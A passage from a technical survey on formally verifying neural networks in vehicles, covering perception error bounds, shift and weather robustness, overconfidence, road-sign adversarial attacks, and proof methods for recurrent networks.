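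The team proved that the network's output never directs the car far to the left on a road that bends to the right, if the features stay within the limits. They could not prove the much more useful guarantee that it never directs the car straight ahead there, and they suspected that the network itself was the main reason. For conditions such as traffic in the next lane, the characteriser was hardly more accurate than chance. The late layers had probably discarded this information because computing the next point didn't require it.

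The proof assumes that the characteriser classifies every image correctly, including those it has never seen. If it misses a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. If 5 per cent of frames show a strong right-hand bend and the characteriser misses 2 per cent of these, one frame in a thousand falls outside the proof, or 108 frames per hour at 30 frames a second. Cheng and colleagues accept that the guarantee becomes statistical in this case. The monitor does not solve the problem, because the features of a misclassified image can lie well within the limits.

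### An error bound in place of the network

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) left the perception network out of the proof. They studied a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a convolutional network that finds lane markings in 512 × 256 pixel images. Other software uses the markings to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A conventional controller computes the steering angle from these two numbers.

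In the proof, a simple rule with a bounded error takes the place of the whole path from camera to numbers. The researchers construct it as follows:

1. They divide the possible positions and directions of the car into regions.
2. In each region, they compare the true distance and angle with the perceived ones and fit a linear formula to the network's typical bias.
3. They compute how far the perceived values may deviate from this formula before the controller could steer the car out of the permitted set of states.
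4. A program analysis tool checks that the car stays in this set for every perceived value within the computed limits.

In the third step, the researchers reverse the usual order. They first derive the permissible error from the safety requirement, then test how often the real network stays within that error. The share of test images on which it does, which they call precision, exceeded 90 per cent under some conditions, but the network's output often fell outside the limits in certain parts of the state space.

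Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the strict requirement they used in the proof, that a measure of the car's deviation must never increase. A simple controller shows the effect. Suppose that it corrects half of the perceived distance from the lane centre at each step. If the car is y metres from the centre and the network's error is e, then

next y = 0.5y − 0.5e

If a car's distance from the centre of its lane must never grow, a car 1 metre from the centre can tolerate an error of up to 1 metre, but a car 5 centimetres from the centre can tolerate only 5 centimetres in the unfavourable direction. This strict rule therefore requires the most accurate perception where the car is safest. A weaker rule, such as staying within 1 metre of the centre, allows larger errors and still keeps the car in its lane.

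This method works for perception networks of any size, because the researchers only need to run the network, not analyse it. It also gives the perception team a measurable target, an error limit in metres and degrees for each region. The method doesn't prove that the network always meets this target. If the precision is 90 per cent, the error exceeds the limit for one image in ten and the proof doesn't cover those images, though such an error doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the precision as the probability that the car is safe, because their test images sample all conditions evenly, whereas some conditions are more common than others in real driving.

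### Images generated from the vehicle's position

A proof can also keep the image network and replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces artificial images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues (2021) trained such a model to draw the view from an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The model has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle to that line, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene.

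Joining the generator to the controller creates a single network that takes these four numbers and outputs a steering command. The image is now internal to the network, so the verifier no longer needs a specification for it. The safety requirement refers to the aircraft's position. With only four inputs, splitting the input ranges is practical again. Sydney Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large set of starting positions.

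The competition includes a benchmark built on this taxiing network. Tools must determine whether the steering command stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear approximation, and nine of them answered all 60 questions. The tools did better here than on any of the image classifiers with thousands of pixels that can vary, except VGG-16.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained no wet runway with glaring reflections, probably no setting of the two appearance numbers will produce one, and the proof doesn't cover how the controller would react. Sydney Katz and colleagues use a recall metric to measure how much of the range of real images a generator covers, which helps them choose the better of two generators. The metric relies on the images they have collected, so it can't detect a kind of scene missing from them. Their proof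 also leaves out random noise in the camera image.

In a similar benchmark for cars, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together they have five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. Each property requires the estimate to stay close to the given distance. The two best tools proved eight of the 21 properties, found counterexamples for 12 and left one undecided. In each counterexample, the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, or the second network may have misjudged a correct picture. Only the second error would matter in a car with a real camera, so an engineer has to look at the image to find out which one occurred.

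## How convolutional perception goes wrong

Proofs about image networks mostly cover small changes to known images. On the road, a network can also fail because an object moves by one pixel, fog forms, or something appears that was not in any training image. Some of these errors come from how convolutional networks shrink images, some from the training images, and one from the ReLU.

### One pixel to the side

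The output of a convolutional layer moves along with the image. Most networks then shrink the image, by max pooling or by moving the filters two pixels at a time, and this breaks the property. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example. Max pooling in pairs turns the signal

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves one place to the left and its first value reappears at the end, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The result is a different pattern with twice the average, not a shifted copy of the first one.

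A shift of two places would have done no harm, because the output would have shifted by one. VGG-16 halves the image's width and height five times, so its output shifts exactly with the image only if the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions, which is the case for one shift in 1,024.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested how often moving an image by one pixel changes a network's top answer. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 classes. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the answer changed up to 30 per cent of the time in some networks. With ordinary crops, like those used in training, it changed between 5 and 14 per cent of the time in five of the six networks.

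Training on shifted images had taught those networks to ignore shifts only in images similar to the training images. Photographers tend to centre a dog's face and fill the frame with it. For photographs framed differently, the rate approached 30 per cent even with ordinary crops. A camera behind a windscreen doesn't centre pedestrians either, so a network adapted from ImageNet may start out trained for the wrong framing.

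Zhang's remedy splits max pooling into two steps. The first step takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 in the example. The second step drops every other value, and this is where the damage occurs. Zhang blurs the signal in between: each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, which gives

0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75

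Dropping every other value now leaves either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The patterns still differ, but both average 0.75. With a somewhat wider blur, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, gave the same answer for two random shifts of an image 91.3 per cent of the time, up from 89.2 per cent. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent.

The improvement is small because the next ReLU can undo the effect of the blur. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single bright pixel blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Depending on the pixel's position, dropping every other value leaves 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1. Both add up to 8, but subtracting 5 from each value and applying ReLU leaves only zeros in the first case and a single 1 in the second. A network that never shrinks the image avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on the small CIFAR-10 images, and it was as accurate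 as a network with downsampling, but large images would require too much computation.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes a network that also replaces the ReLUs with polynomials, which removes the linear pieces that most complete verifiers depend on. The network is immune to shifts in which the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. Real cameras don't produce such shifts, because new scenery enters the picture when a camera turns. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that an adversary who chooses a realistic one-pixel shift can still noticeably change this network's internal representation of about one image in ten.

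Newer networks are less sensitive to small image shifts, even without special measures to reduce that sensitivity. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, a random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's answer for 5.5 per cent of images, compared with 2.1 per cent for the large version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 2.4 per cent for DINOv2, which uses attention. At a rate of 2.1 per cent, the label of an object moving one pixel per frame would change about 0.6 times a second at 30 frames per second. A car's classifier would probably change labels less often, because it doesn't have to distinguish between a thousand classes, many of them nearly alike.

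Object detectors are also sensitive to small shifts. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020), Manfredi and Wang tested three detectors at the navigation company TomTom. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. For each image, they picked the most and least favourable shifts of at most one pixel.

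| Detector | Unshifted images | Least favourable shifts | Most favourable shifts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

A random shift lowers the score much less than these gaps suggest, because it will help in some images and hurt in others. But the gaps are as large as the differences between the detectors, so a ranking on one fixed set of images is weak evidence of which detector is best. Blurring before downsampling reduced the gap for Faster R-CNN to 4.6 points. Manfredi and Wang report a similar improvement for RetinaNet, but the best and worst scores they publish for it differ by 7.2 points, which would be a wider gap than without blurring.

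They also tested whether the detector's output grid contributes to the gap. The grid is coarser than the image, so an object can cross from one cell to the next when it moves by a pixel. Giving CenterNet a grid as fine as the image only reduced the gap from 8.1 to 7.6. For larger displacements, training matters more. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023), a Faster R-CNN trained without varying the objects' positions worked well only near the usual position, while one trained with strongly varied positions worked evenly across the whole range.

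A fully connected network that receives an image has no built-in shift equivariance. It could learn the weights of a convolution, but Zhang notes that in practice it doesn't, so it handles shifts worse than a convolutional network. Shift equivariance doesn't apply to a controller that receives five measurements, because they have no positions to shift. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so delaying its input delays its output equally once the effect of the starting state has faded. If it receives only every second reading, however, it can miss a spike that lasts for one reading, depending on when the spike occurs. A recurrent network that processes a convolutional network's detections also receives any flicker in them, though it can smooth some of it.

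### Texture, position and surroundings

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and networks pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. People mostly go by shape, but ResNet-50 classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence. Its second choice was "indri", a kind of lemur, with 26.4 per cent, and "cat" was not among its top three.

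The structure of a convolutional network makes relying on texture easy to learn. Many classifiers average each feature over the whole image just before the last layer, which discards where the feature occurred. If the features are small patches of tyre tread, a wheel and a strip of torn rubber on the road can give the same result. But deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image, so the structure doesn't prevent a network from learning shapes. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the texture of a different picture. Texture no longer predicted the class, and the network learned to use shape. The bias therefore depends heavily on the training images, so a finding about ImageNet classifiers doesn't show how strongly a detector trained on road scenes relies on texture.

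Convolutional networks can also learn to rely on an object's position, even though they apply the same weights everywhere in the image. To keep the output as large as the input, designers usually surround the image with zeros. A filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 then turns a uniform row of ones into 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, and a second such layer gives 5, 8, 9, 9. The values near the border differ from those further in, and each layer carries the difference deeper into the image. A network can use this to learn that the sky is at the top and the road at the bottom. This is usually helpful for a camera at a fixed height, but it may mislead the network just before the top of a steep hill, where the horizon is not in its usual place in the image.

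An object's surroundings can also affect whether a detector recognises it. Manfredi and Wang cite work in which pasting an object into a picture caused detectors to miss or misname other objects elsewhere in it. An extra object in one corner of a camera image can therefore affect whether a car detects a pedestrian in another corner.

These problems also affect other kinds of neural network. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the right answer in the training data, including cues that fail later. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it can learn to associate an object with a position even more easily. Recurrent networks learn misleading cues from how data changes over time, like the predictor described earlier that learns to repeat the current value.

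### Fog, blur and noise

Bad weather changes every pixel at once, and a convolutional filter can amplify the resulting noise. For example, a filter with weights −1, 2, −1 responds to fine lines and outputs zero on a smooth grey road. If each pixel carries independent noise of typical size 1, the filter's output has noise of typical size √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4. The blur filter from Zhang's remedy reduces the same noise to about 0.6.

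Fog has the opposite effect. It mixes whitish light with the light from an object. The filter's weights add up to zero, so the added white cancels out, but the response to the object shrinks along with the contrast. Suppose a lane marking gives a response of 1 in clear air, and the unit subtracts 0.4 before its ReLU and outputs 0.6. If fog leaves only 40 per cent of the contrast, the response is 0.4 and the output is zero. The next layer receives the same zero from this unit as it would without a lane marking.

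Zhang measured such effects on ResNet-50 with simulated corruptions of ImageNet photographs. The table shows the share of wrong answers for the ordinary network and for one that blurs before downsampling:

| Corruption | Ordinary network | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Greater brightness | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| Fog | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| Motion blur | 61.4% | 61.6% |
| Snow | 67.8% | 66.8% |
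| Random noise | 68.7% | 64.3% |

Blurring helps most against noise, as expected from the arithmetic, and not at all against motion blur. Even with blurring, the network misclassifies two in three snowy images. These figures show that good accuracy in clear conditions is a poor predictor of accuracy in bad ones. They don't give the error rate of a current car in real snowfall, because they come from an older classifier tested on holiday-style photographs with artificial snow.

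Manfredi and Wang, reviewing earlier studies, write that detectors' performance also falls significantly with noise, blur and changing weather. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) provides a benchmark for detectors and a program that adds corruptions to any image. Developers can run the same test on each new version of a detector, though simulated fog may differ from real fog.

A recurrent network can average out noise that changes from frame to frame, but fog may last for the whole drive, leaving no clearer earlier frames to use. New conditions also affect networks that don't process images. The recurrent sideslip estimator from Porsche and Stuttgart, for example, was much less accurate on snow than on dry roads. A fully connected controller performs worse when its measurements fall outside the range of its training data, though a proof can at least allow for small measurement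 errors.

### Confidence far from the training data

A car could cope with many of these errors if the network reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent confidence, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995 per cent.

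A classifier might distinguish cyclists from pedestrians by their speed v in metres per second, giving "cyclist" the score v − 3 and "pedestrian" the score 0. At 3 m/s it assigns each class a probability of 50 per cent, and at 5 m/s it assigns "cyclist" 88 per cent. An object moving at 50 m/s is neither, but the classifier assigns "cyclist" an even higher probability, which falls short of 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻²¹.

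Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any ReLU classifier behaves like this. The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces. The region in which a piece applies is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
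2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The inputs αx form a ray. The ray can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so after a finite number of crossings it remains in one region for good.
3. In that region, each score has the form α · s + a, with a fixed slope s and constant a for each class. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead without limit, and its confidence tends to 1.

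The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, and these are extremely rare unless the network treats two classes identically. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the effect to larger inputs. With a divisor of 10, the classifier above is still 99 per cent confident at 50 m/s.

Pixel values have limits, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training images, and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Ordinary networks still did poorly in tests. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9 per cent confident in its classification, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. On four data sets, ordinary networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of these images.

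Their remedy is to train the network to give all classes equal confidence on noise images. These images make up half of each batch, and an attack first alters them to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible confidence is 10 per cent. "Accepted" is the share of images with confidence above a threshold that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images exceed.

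| Images | Ordinary training: confidence | Ordinary training: accepted | Noise training: confidence | Noise training: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered by an attack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |

The training nearly eliminates confident answers to noise without reducing accuracy, but it makes no difference for photographs of other everyday things. This matters for cars because an unfamiliar object on the road, such as a fallen mattress, looks far more like the training images than like noise. The theorem also still applies to the retrained network, although inputs must be larger to produce complete confidence.

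Another remedy is an ensemble, in which developers train several networks separately and average their confidences. Far along a ray, each network is almost certain of some class, so the average approaches the share of networks that predict the winning class. With five networks and two classes, that share can only be 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Disagreement between the networks is then a useful warning, but they will not always disagree. In the speed example, every network would learn that faster objects are cyclists, so all five would classify an object moving at 50 m/s as a cyclist. Hein and colleagues consider ensembles useful for correcting confidence on familiar kinds of input but, citing earlier experiments, not for detecting unfamiliar ones.

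A separate generative model can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs by estimating how probable an image is. Hein and colleagues cite studies in which such models assigned high probabilities to images entirely unlike their training images, so this detector can be overconfident too.

The theorem covers both fully connected and convolutional networks. It applies more directly to fully connected networks that receive speeds or temperatures, because these have no fixed upper limit as pixel values do. A recurrent network with ReLUs, unrolled over a fixed number of steps, is also piecewise linear, so the same argument works if the values across the whole input sequence grow. In an LSTM, every entry of the hidden state stays between −1 and 1. If a linear layer computes the class scores from the hidden state, the scores are bounded and the confidence can't tend to 1. It can still be very high, since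 with 64 entries one class's score can easily exceed the others by 10.

### Altered road signs

Attackers can cause errors deliberately by searching for a change to an image that a person barely notices but that alters the network's answer. This works partly because an image has so many pixels, and small changes to each can add up. If a score depends on 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction moves the score by 1. A fully connected network that takes images as input is equally exposed, but a controller with five inputs is less so because it has far fewer inputs to change.

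Researchers have printed such changes on stickers and posters to fool networks that detect road signs. Some make a network miss a real sign, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The attacks worked against the research networks they were designed for in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of cases, close to or above the published rates. Certified training, described earlier, offers little protection here, because it covers tiny changes to every pixel, while a sticker makes large changes to a few.

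Evidence from cars on sale was scarce. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack on a commercial recognition system in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues tested stop signs and 25 mph signs on four unnamed car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed the attacks on public networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks transferred between networks in this way. However, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

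Wang and colleagues think that memory is a major reason for the difference. The cars they tested appear to store a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of 20 independent moments would hide the sign throughout in only 12 per cent of approaches. Successive frames resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be higher. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, attacks with published success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

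The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. If the network has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a fake sign as real at each of the 20 moments, the car stores the sign in 88 per cent of approaches. A recurrent network that retains detections would have the same trade-off. The road tests covered only hidden signs, so the low success rate doesn't show that these cars resist false ones.

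## Proving properties of recurrent networks

A recurrent network's output depends on its hidden state, so a proof has to cover whole sequences of inputs, and the specification has to define which sequences can occur.

### Specifying a sequence

The simplest specification gives each input a range that applies at every time step. Suppose a network reads the car's speed 20 times a second, and the range is 0 to 50 m/s. This range allows the speed to jump from 0 to 50 m/s between two readings. A verifier may return such a sequence as a counterexample, though no car can produce it. If the car never brakes or accelerates harder than 10 m/s², successive speeds differ by at most 0.5 m/s. Adding this condition to the specification rules out such jumps.

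Robustness specifications instead start from a recorded sequence and let every reading change by up to ε. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) also computes how far a single time step can change while the others stay fixed. The network is probably most sensitive to disturbances at the step with the smallest guaranteed margin.

Other requirements concern the order of events, for example "after three misfires in a row, the warning light comes on and stays on". Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) applies this logic to neural controllers with memory.

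The specification for a controller also has to cover its hidden state, the numbers it keeps in memory. A car can arrive 20 metres behind a lorry in many ways, and each leaves different numbers there. If the verifier allows any hidden state within wide bounds, it may report a collision that starts from a hidden state no drive could produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that verification needs the set of hidden states that can actually occur. It proves that measuring how far a network violates a requirement over this set is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. It therefore gives a probabilistic answer.

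### Unrolling

The proof methods for networks without cycles also work on an unrolled recurrent network, but the unrolled network grows with every time step. A recurrent network with 100 units that runs 20 steps a second unrolls to 5,000 units after 2.5 seconds of driving and 7.2 million after an hour.

As with convolutional filters, reusing the same weights doesn't reduce the number of cases. The verifier may have to split on each ReLU separately at every step, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of steps.

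Unrolling a real automotive network over even a short stretch of driving can make it too large to verify. The eight-layer sideslip estimator from Bosch and the Politecnico di Torino runs at 500 steps a second, so each second of driving unrolls into between 160,000 and 400,000 LSTM units.

### How input errors grow

A single recurrent unit shows why long sequences are difficult even without the added size:

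hₜ = ReLU(w · hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Suppose each input can be wrong by up to ε. The error in the hidden state is multiplied by w at every step, and a new error of up to ε joins it. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so after T steps the error is at most

ε · (1 + w + w² + … + wᵀ⁻¹)

After 50 steps, this is about 9.95ε for w = 0.9 and about 1,164ε for w = 1.1. After an hour, it is about 10ε for w = 0.9, but for w = 1.1 it is ε times a number with almost 3,000 digits.

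Whether the error reaches this limit depends on the inputs. If they are all positive, the ReLU stays active and a constant error of ε builds up to the limit. A better verifier can't help in that case, because the network itself is too sensitive. But if the hidden state starts at zero and every input is close to −1, the state stays at zero, and small input errors have no effect even with w = 1.1. A verifier can use this only if it tracks which ReLUs are inactive.

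*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to state space models, a newer kind of recurrent network that updates its hidden state linearly using a matrix A. Over T steps, an error can grow by a factor of up to ‖A‖ᵀ, where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The paper concludes that no certification method gives meaningful results on long sequences if ‖A‖ is 1 or more.

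That is true for a single unit but too strong for several. If A has the rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), ‖A‖ is 1.5 and ‖A‖⁵⁰ is about 640 million, yet the entries of A⁵⁰ are all below 10⁻¹². Errors grow for a step or two and then shrink towards zero. A verifier can detect this by analysing several steps together, but not by bounding each step separately.

### Invariants for the hidden state

An invariant makes unrolling unnecessary. With w = 0.9 and inputs between −1 and 1, the interval from 0 to 10 is an invariant, because the largest possible next value is 0.9 · 10 + 1 = 10 and ReLU excludes anything below 0. If the hidden state starts at zero, this calculation proves that it never exceeds 10, however long the drive lasts. With w = 1.1, the hidden state has no upper limit, because a constant input of 1 makes it grow forever.

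Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, automated the search for such limits. Their program works as follows:

1. It proposes a limit for each hidden value that grows in proportion to the number of steps so far.
2. It treats the old hidden values as ordinary inputs that obey these limits, and asks a verifier for networks without cycles to prove that the new values obey the limits for the next step.
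3. It uses the proved limits to check the specification, again on a single step.
4. If the limits fail in step 2, it loosens them. If they are too loose for step 3, it tightens them.

One example is a unit that computes hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) from inputs between −3 and 3. A limit of 3 per step passes the check because each step adds only one input, so the output can't exceed 15 within five steps. The network used for these checks has only one more input than the original, which represents time.

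On a small speaker recognition network, the program proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had no answer after 24 hours. The researchers then ran the program on 2,850 robustness questions, using six networks of about 220 units over 2 to 20 steps. It proved 1,919 of them, or 67 per cent, with a median time of about five seconds, and could not decide the other 931.

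These questions were easier than those a carmaker would ask. Each network had only one or two recurrent layers of two to eight units, and fully connected layers made up most of the rest. The original sound sample was the same at every step, though the perturbation could vary. Each question also covered only whether the runner-up could overtake the winning speaker, so a proof doesn't rule out a third speaker doing so.

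Another weakness is that the limits grow in proportion to time. In the example with w = 0.9, the first input can raise the hidden state from 0 to 1, so the limit must rise by at least 1 per step. After 50 steps it allows 50, although the true maximum is 9.95, and after an hour it allows 72,000. In experiments by Jacoby and colleagues, the program generally proved fewer properties over longer times because the limits kept growing while the hidden values hardly did. A constant limit, like the 10 above, would avoid this.

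### Bounds for LSTM gates

LSTMs are harder because their gates multiply one varying quantity by another. Suppose a gate value g lies between 0 and 1, and the cell entry c that it multiplies lies between −1 and 1. Two linear upper limits on the product are

g · c ≤ g

g · c ≤ c − g + 1

Neither limit is best everywhere. When g = 1 and c = −1, the product is −1 and the limit c − g + 1 is exact, but the limit g gives 1. When g = 0 and c = 1, the product is 0 and the limit g is exact, but c − g + 1 gives 2. When g = 0.5 and c = 0, the product is 0 and both limits give 0.5.

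Splitting also helps less than it does with ReLUs, because halving the range of g or c only halves the largest gap between the product and its linear bounds. Each LSTM unit has three such products at every time step, one for each gate.

Each linear limit is a plane when plotted over g and c. Ko and colleagues enclosed each product between an upper and a lower plane, choosing their tilt by numerical search. They then propagated the bounds backwards from the output to the first time step. As far as they knew, these were the first guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks, including LSTMs. A server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours to compute the bounds for 1,000 samples with four time steps, and a day for 14 steps. The perturbation that the method could certify generally shrank as the sequences became longer.

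Later methods choose the planes differently. Cert-RNN (Tianyu Du and colleagues, 2021) uses formulas for the different cases instead of a numerical search. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents Prover, which finds the planes by linear programming and adapts them to the property. For example, if a violation could occur only near g = 1, the plane c − g + 1 is the useful one, even if another has a smaller average gap. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) has a version that uses several planes for each product. For instance, using both limits above is exact at all four corners.

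### Splits and star sets

Branch and bound works on unrolled networks too, but the verifier has to choose which time step to split. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) estimated how much each hidden value contributes to the answer and split the most influential ones, starting with the earliest. An early split is more useful because the tighter bound carries over into every later step.

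They tested the method on networks that read small images or pen strokes as sequences. For each sample, they raised the perturbation radius in steps of 0.001 until the bounds alone failed, and then tried up to 31 splits at that radius. The table shows their results for LSTMs that read handwritten digits, added up over four network sizes with 50 images each:

| Time steps | Bounds alone failed | Proved after splitting | Share |
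|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 70 | 55% |
| 2 | 176 | 112 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 | 89 | 45% |
| 7 | 200 | 42 | 21% |

This method already has difficulty with seven steps, and its largest LSTM had only 32 units. A sample counts as proved if splitting certifies the first radius at which the bounds failed, so a success may mean that the certified radius grew by only 0.001.

Simple recurrent networks allowed longer sequences but showed the same decline. With 64 ReLU units, splitting made the proof succeed for 32 of 50 images at 8 steps and 12 of 50 at 32 steps.

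Star sets give tighter bounds by preserving relationships between hidden values. Suppose one hidden value is a and another is 1 − a, for some a between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but a verifier that stores only the two ranges can show only that the sum is between 0 and 2. A star set stores both values as formulas in a, together with linear constraints on a, so it gives the correct sum.

For a recurrent network, the verifier carries the star from step to step, and each new reading adds a variable. A linear layer only changes the formulas, so the set remains exact. An undecided ReLU splits the star in two. With two undecided ReLUs at every step, one star can become 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, stars after 50 steps. The verifier can instead enclose both halves in one larger star, which keeps the proof sound but makes it less precise. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, offers both the exact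 and the approximate method, and Ladner and colleagues list recurrent networks among the kinds it supports. Hoang-Dung Tran, Danil Prokhorov and colleagues published the extension to recurrent networks in 2023. Prokhorov had written about using such networks to detect misfires 15 years earlier.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

A finite automaton has a limited number of states and moves between them according to its input. Suppose a warning light should come on after three misfires in a row and stay on. An automaton for this has four states, three for zero, one or two misfires in a row and one for the light being on. With two possible inputs, misfire or normal firing, it has eight transitions. A program can check all eight, which proves the property for sequences of any length.

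In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a method for extracting an automaton from a trained recurrent network. An algorithm runs the network on chosen sequences and builds an automaton that classifies them the same way. It then searches for a sequence that the two classify differently, and uses any it finds to improve the automaton. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites later work that checks properties on a simpler surrogate model in a similar way.

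A proof about the automaton holds for the network only if the two agree on every sequence, which the search doesn't generally establish. For example, a network might match the four-state automaton on every sequence of up to 100 firings, but switch the light off after 1,000 normal ones because its memory slowly fades. The network would then lack a property that had been proved for the automaton. At 600 firings a second, this fault would appear within two seconds of driving. Extraction is therefore better suited to finding faults and understanding a network than to certifying it.

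The method also needs a limited number of distinct inputs. An input with only two values, misfire or no misfire, is easy to handle, but five sensors with ten levels each produce 100,000 combinations. Rounding the readings to ten levels also discards details that the network can use.

### Stability and its price

A developer can also train the network so that the influence of earlier hidden states shrinks at a guaranteed rate. A recurrent network is contractive if, whenever two copies with different hidden states receive the same inputs, the distance between those states is multiplied by at most a fixed factor λ < 1 at every step. A ReLU layer meets this condition if the absolute values of the recurrent weights in each row add up to no more than λ. In the one-unit example, w = 0.9 satisfies this and w = 1.1 does not.

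Contraction makes unrolling useful for a drive of any length. With w = 0.9 and a hidden state between 0 and 10, whatever happened 66 steps ago can change the current state by at most

0.9⁶⁶ · 10 ≈ 0.0096

An engineer can therefore unroll 66 steps from a hidden state of zero, allow for an extra error of 0.01, and get a guarantee that holds throughout the drive. In 2018, John Miller and Moritz Hardt proved more generally that a feed-forward network that receives only recent inputs can approximate a stable recurrent network. In their experiments, stable networks often did as well as unrestricted ones.

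But some tasks require a long memory. Prokhorov's network, described earlier, had to tell a smooth wave from a sawtooth long after both had dropped to zero. In a contractive network with λ = 0.9, the difference between the hidden states left by the two signals shrinks to about 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size after 300 steps, far too small to distinguish from rounding error or noise. With λ = 0.99, about 5 per cent remains, but the guarantee is weaker, because input errors can add up to 100ε instead of 10ε.

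The accuracy lost to contraction therefore depends on the task. A network that predicts the air-fuel ratio needs to retain information about fuel on the intake port wall only until the fuel evaporates, so contraction probably reduces its accuracy only slightly. But if a network has to retain a speed limit sign for several kilometres, its memory can't decay at a fixed rate per step unless another component stores the sign.

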